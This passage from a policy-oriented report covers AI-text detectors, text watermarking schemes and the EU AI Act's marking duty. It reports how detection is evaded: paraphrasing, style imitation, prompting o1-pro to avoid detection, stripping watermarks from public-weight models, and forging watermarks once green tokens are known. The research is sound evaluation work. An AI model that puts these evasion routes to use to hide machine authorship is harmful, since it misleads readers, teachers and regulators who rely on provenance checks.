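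Detection rates varied widely around this average. Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts and 92% of the Mistral chat model's, but only 62% from the Mistral model without chat training. It did worst on news articles that this last model wrote by drawing words at random with a "repetition penalty", which makes words already used less likely. Binoculars caught 0.1% of these. This failure follows from the formula, because both settings push a model away from its most likely words, which raises the score towards the human average.

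Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested Binoculars on 150 human articles and 150 articles on the same topics written by newer models. They used its standard threshold, which maximises accuracy, and a stricter one meant to reduce false positives. For the last group of articles, they prompted OpenAI's o1-pro to evade detection.

| Detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, evading | False positives |
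|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, standard | 100% | 93% | 60% | 73% | 7% | 2 of 150 |
| Binoculars, strict | 97% | 80% | 13% | 10% | 0% | 0 of 150 |
| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 100% | 77% | 47% | 1 of 150 |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 3 of 150 |

Each group had 30 machine-written articles, so small differences mean little, but at the strict threshold the number detected fell from 29 for GPT-4o to 3 for o1-pro. A user who followed the paper's advice to keep false accusations very rare would have missed most of o1-pro's writing, even without any attempt at evasion.

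Binoculars still detects some machine text easily. *Gen-Review* (2025) reports that, at a threshold of about 0.85, Binoculars caught every machine-written peer review in a large collection. A model wrote these reviews entirely, whereas many people use a model to revise their own drafts.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested detectors on revised text in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Binoculars and three other open detectors each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. These versions included GPT-4 models from 2023, so the age of the detectors cannot be the whole explanation. Abstracts are also short, and a rewritten one keeps much of its author's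 content and phrasing. Choosing another threshold would not solve the problem, because the four detectors ranked rewrites above human abstracts only a little more often than chance.

Visokay and colleagues found a similar weakness in essays and scientific texts that people had written with current models. The models typically produced about three-quarters of the words, yet Binoculars flagged only 34% of the texts. It caught 15% of machine text in languages other than English. Replacing the Falcon models with a pair from Alibaba's Qwen family raised this to 28%, which somewhat supports the idea that a more multilingual pair would help. However, the Qwen pair did poorly in English, with an AUC of 0.70.

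With a threshold of 0.901, Binoculars thus still produces acceptably few false positives on long, edited English prose, including prose by non-native writers. At that threshold, it does not reliably detect text from newer models, and no threshold makes it reliable for text that a person and a model wrote together.

### Detectors trained on examples

Commercial detectors such as Pangram, which are trained on large collections of labelled human and machine text, have outperformed Binoculars in most recent comparisons. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of their pages from before 2022, and it flagged 2 as machine-written. It also detected 71% of machine text in other languages.

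Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The detectors each caught at least 99% of the passages the models wrote from a plain request. When the models first read five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The detectors missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing. Of 495 human passages, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19.

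The examples used to train a detector go out of date, a problem that zero-shot detection should avoid. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on the next one. This usually worked well, but a detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99% of rewrites by Llama 4 and only 3.8% of those by its successor in the study, Muse-Glimmer, whose vocabulary was very different. Pangram flagged just 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

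Binoculars can still be useful alongside a trained detector because the two make different mistakes about human writing. Visokay and colleagues ran it together with a smaller, openly released model from Pangram's developer. Of 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged only 0.3%, about the rate expected if their errors were independent. Their misses on machine text overlapped more. Each detector caught about 72% of the RAID sample, and both caught the same 58%. Requiring both to agree cuts false accusations by roughly nine-tenths compared with Binoculars alone, but loses about a fifth of its detections.

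## What the two papers imply for rules on marking and detecting AI text

Both papers briefly state how people should use detectors. The press coverage listed on Goldblum's curriculum vitae includes a 2024 Business Insider article titled "A New AI Detection Tool May Have Solved False Positives for Student Writing", but the papers are more cautious than that headline about classroom use. All the co-authors share the papers' policy views, which cannot be attributed to Goldblum alone.

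### When a detector is worth using

Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that the value of detection depends on the setting. In a classroom, a false accusation is serious, while a correct detection does almost nothing for a student's learning. A social media platform that filters spam and fake news can tolerate more errors if the watermark is one signal among several and the terms of service explain its limits.

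How certain an accuser needs to be that a machine wrote a text depends on the setting. Suppose a correct accusation brings a benefit B and a false one does harm C. Accusing someone is worthwhile only if the probability that a machine wrote the text exceeds C / (B + C). That probability has to be above 99% if the harm is 100 times the benefit, but only above 50% if the two are equal.

Suppose a machine wrote one essay in 100. If a detector caught 90% of machine text at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, as Binoculars is claimed to do, 98.9% of the essays it flagged would be machine-written, just short of the stricter requirement. At the false-positive rate of 0.33% that Binoculars had on essays by learners of English, only 73% would be.

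In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a policy guide for the Brookings Institution, Srinivasan (2024) is stricter, and doubts that even a 1% false-positive rate is low enough for filtering spam. The disagreement is mostly about what happens to a post after it is flagged. A large platform could not tolerate deleting 1% of honest posts, but it might tolerate giving them a second check.

Hans and colleagues suggest that Binoculars could be used to monitor platforms and filter training data. They caution that detectors are not worth using everywhere just because they exist, and that anyone who deploys one must still check its effects. For example, Binoculars labels the US Constitution as machine-written. That label may be acceptable in a search for plagiarism, but it would lead a developer filtering training data to discard the document.

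### The case for requiring watermarks

The strongest argument for legally requiring watermarks is that most people do not try to hide machine-written text. Such text is hard to identify without a watermark, but according to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, people have to make an effort to avoid detection when there is one. The experiments support this for text that people copy unchanged.

Watermarks should also treat native and non-native writers more evenly than post-hoc detectors do, because a person's vocabulary should not affect how often their words match a pattern set by a secret key.

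A law that covers every company could also remove much of the competitive disadvantage of watermarking. If only one company marks its text, users who dislike watermarks can switch to another. Watermarking appears to have little effect on text quality, judging by Google's test on live Gemini users.

Srinivasan considers it realistic to make evasion harder, so that detectors can identify most text from popular models. That aim is modest, but it fits the evidence better than a promise to identify every machine-written text. On Srinivasan's view, watermarks would be of limited use in high-stakes settings.

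### What a requirement cannot reach

A watermark requirement is hardest to enforce on models with public weights, which anyone can download and run. Watermarks like the green list come from the program that draws each next token, not from the model itself, so a person who runs the model can leave them out. The same person can also use the model to paraphrase watermarked text from a commercial chatbot, and the 2026 tests suggest that this would usually remove the watermark.

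Each company's detector also finds only that company's watermark, so a negative result from Google's detector doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, describes the same problem with images, which fact-checkers have to upload to each company's system separately.

Checking a text against many detectors also raises the risk of a false positive. If 50 independent detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1%, a human-written text has about a 39% chance of triggering at least one. If each rate is 1 in 100,000, the combined risk is about 1 in 2,000. Shared detection therefore needs very strict thresholds, which make short or edited AI texts harder to detect.

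Short texts are a problem even with a single detector. To flag a 200-token text at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the green-list method requires about 38% of the tokens to be green, compared with 25% by chance. A watermarked story can easily exceed that share, but a watermarked list of facts or piece of code may not.

### Who holds the key

Someone has to keep the watermark's key secret and check suspect texts for the watermark. Luan and colleagues point out that a law requiring text to be detectable therefore also requires a detection service. The company running it may not want to admit that its model wrote a harmful text. Anyone who submits a confidential document has to show it to the company and trust the company's answer.

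Their system, VOW, addresses both problems with a cryptographic exchange. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Before using the watermark, the company publishes a signed record that commits it to one key k and one detection rule.
2. The person checking a text converts each token and its preceding context into a mathematical value h, then disguises it by raising it to a random secret power r.
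3. The company raises the disguised value to the power k and returns the result, h^(rk), with a proof that it used the promised key.
4. The person checks the proof and removes r, which leaves h^k. This value determines whether the token is green.
5. The person counts the green tokens and calculates the result without the company's help.

The company learns how many tokens the person checked, but not what they were. It can refuse to answer, but it cannot pass off a false answer as correct. The person can later give the text and the record of the exchange to a reviewer, who can confirm the result without the key.

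A detector open to everyone is more useful to honest readers, but open access is risky with VOW. Anyone who can learn which tokens are green can assemble a text from them that the detector will attribute to the company's model. Luan and colleagues produced such forgeries against all three green-list detectors they tested. The same information would presumably help someone remove a watermark by choosing red tokens.

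### Measuring use without identifying texts

Some users object to watermarks altogether. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, report that Anthropic drew accusations of surveillance when it introduced a text watermark in its Claude models. They argue that accurate detection can defeat itself by giving users a reason to paraphrase.

Their alternative measures how much text in a large collection came from a model, while revealing little about any single text. A keyed function colours each complete response green or red, with equal probability. The program always returns a green response. It returns a red one with probability e^(−ε) and otherwise generates a new response, repeating the process up to a fixed limit. A smaller ε gives users more privacy.

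With ε = 1, about 73% of watermarked responses are green, compared with 50% of other texts, so a green result for a single text is weak evidence that the model wrote it. If a teacher thought there was a 20% chance that a student had used the model, a green result would raise that chance to only about 27%. Across 2,000 texts, however, a green share of 57% would imply that about 30% came from the model, since (0.57 − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50) ≈ 0.30.

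In tests on 2,000 passages of web text with ε = 1, nine in ten estimates fell within about 7 percentage points either way. The method was less precise on 100 essays answering the same question, where the typical error was about 11 points even with the weaker privacy of ε = 2. That is enough to follow a broad trend, but not to compare two school classes.

The method also depends on people not editing the text. The colour comes from the exact sequence of tokens that the function takes as input, so changing one of them effectively picks the text's colour again at random. If many people edit their responses, the estimate will be too low. Han and Hashimoto hope that better privacy would make people less inclined to edit, but their experiments did not test how users behave.

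### What European law requires

The European Union has chosen to make individual texts detectable. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable and detectable form. The Commission says the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", allowing for cost and the limits of each type of content.

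The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, delayed it until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems.

A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026, gives the details. Companies that sign it can rely on its measures to show that they comply with the law. Others have to show that their own measures are adequate. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the final code, describes its main requirements for text:

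- Providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Shorter text is exempt.
- One layer of marking is enough for free-form text, because it cannot carry metadata. Most other content needs at least two.
- By 2 February 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a standard way to send a text to the right detector.
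- Detection must in principle be free, though smaller providers may charge for heavy use.

The 200-token threshold is reasonable for unaltered, open-ended text, since detectors have performed well at that length, but it is optimistic for software code and factual answers. The European Commission's drafters knew this was difficult. In the first draft of the transparency code, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), they asked for advice on how to mark software code and very short texts.

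The demand for robustness is harder to meet. Detection after human rewriting took about 800 tokens on average in the 2023 study, four times the code's threshold, and newer paraphrasing tools damaged watermarks far more in the 2026 tests. The law can still be workable because it requires only what is technically feasible, but a provider could then comply with a watermark that one paraphrase removes. Regulators would have to decide how much rewriting a watermark should survive.

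Detectors should be able to work together, since a common service can send a text to several companies without sharing their keys. But false positives would still accumulate across detectors, so the code would need to limit the error rate of the whole search as well as that of each detector.

The code also limits who can use the least reliable methods. According to the law firm PLMJ, only specialists will have access to watermark detection in free-form text. This should reduce both forgery and careless accusations. However, ordinary readers will often be unable to check a suspicious text, and a wrongly accused writer may be unable to repeat the test.

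Public-weight models remain the largest gap in the rules. The legal duty falls on providers of AI systems, so a company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model must mark its output. Freshfields reports that the final code softened the requirements for marking in the model itself. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, had asked for stronger requirements on public-weight models in its response to the second draft. Stronger rules might persuade developers to include watermarking by default, but no current test shows that they could stop a determined user from removing it.

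California has taken a narrower approach. Its law, as Luan and colleagues describe it, requires large providers to offer a free public detection tool for images, video and audio, but not text. The law therefore avoids the hardest detection problem, but the tools it requires will not help a reader check a suspicious essay or product review.

### Which companies mark their text

Google introduced text watermarking in 2024, before the European duty applied. Anthropic followed in 2026, saying it did so to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google's SynthID-Text that uses Anthropic's own key. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg writes in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* that users cannot turn it off.

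Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the supported models, including several from before August 2026. Some of these older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses its words. The detector is in private preview for selected businesses and for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, but the list doesn't include individual students or writers.

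OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have also signed the provider section of the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Signing commits a company to the code but does not show that its text watermark already works. The Commission's list from September 2026 does not include xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Companies can comply with the law without signing the code, so their absence does not mean they have refused to mark text.

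Even a correct detection can lead to a false accusation. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it would get a watermarked text, even though the argument is the student's own. Heavy editing by Claude can also leave a watermark, while light proofreading may add too few new words for the watermark to be detected.

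A watermark's calculated false-positive rate does not cover such cases, because it is the chance that a text written without the model will appear marked, and the student's essay did pass through the model. Schools that forbid all use of AI could treat the watermark as evidence of a violation, but those that allow translation or editing would need other evidence, such as drafts, to establish who did the work.
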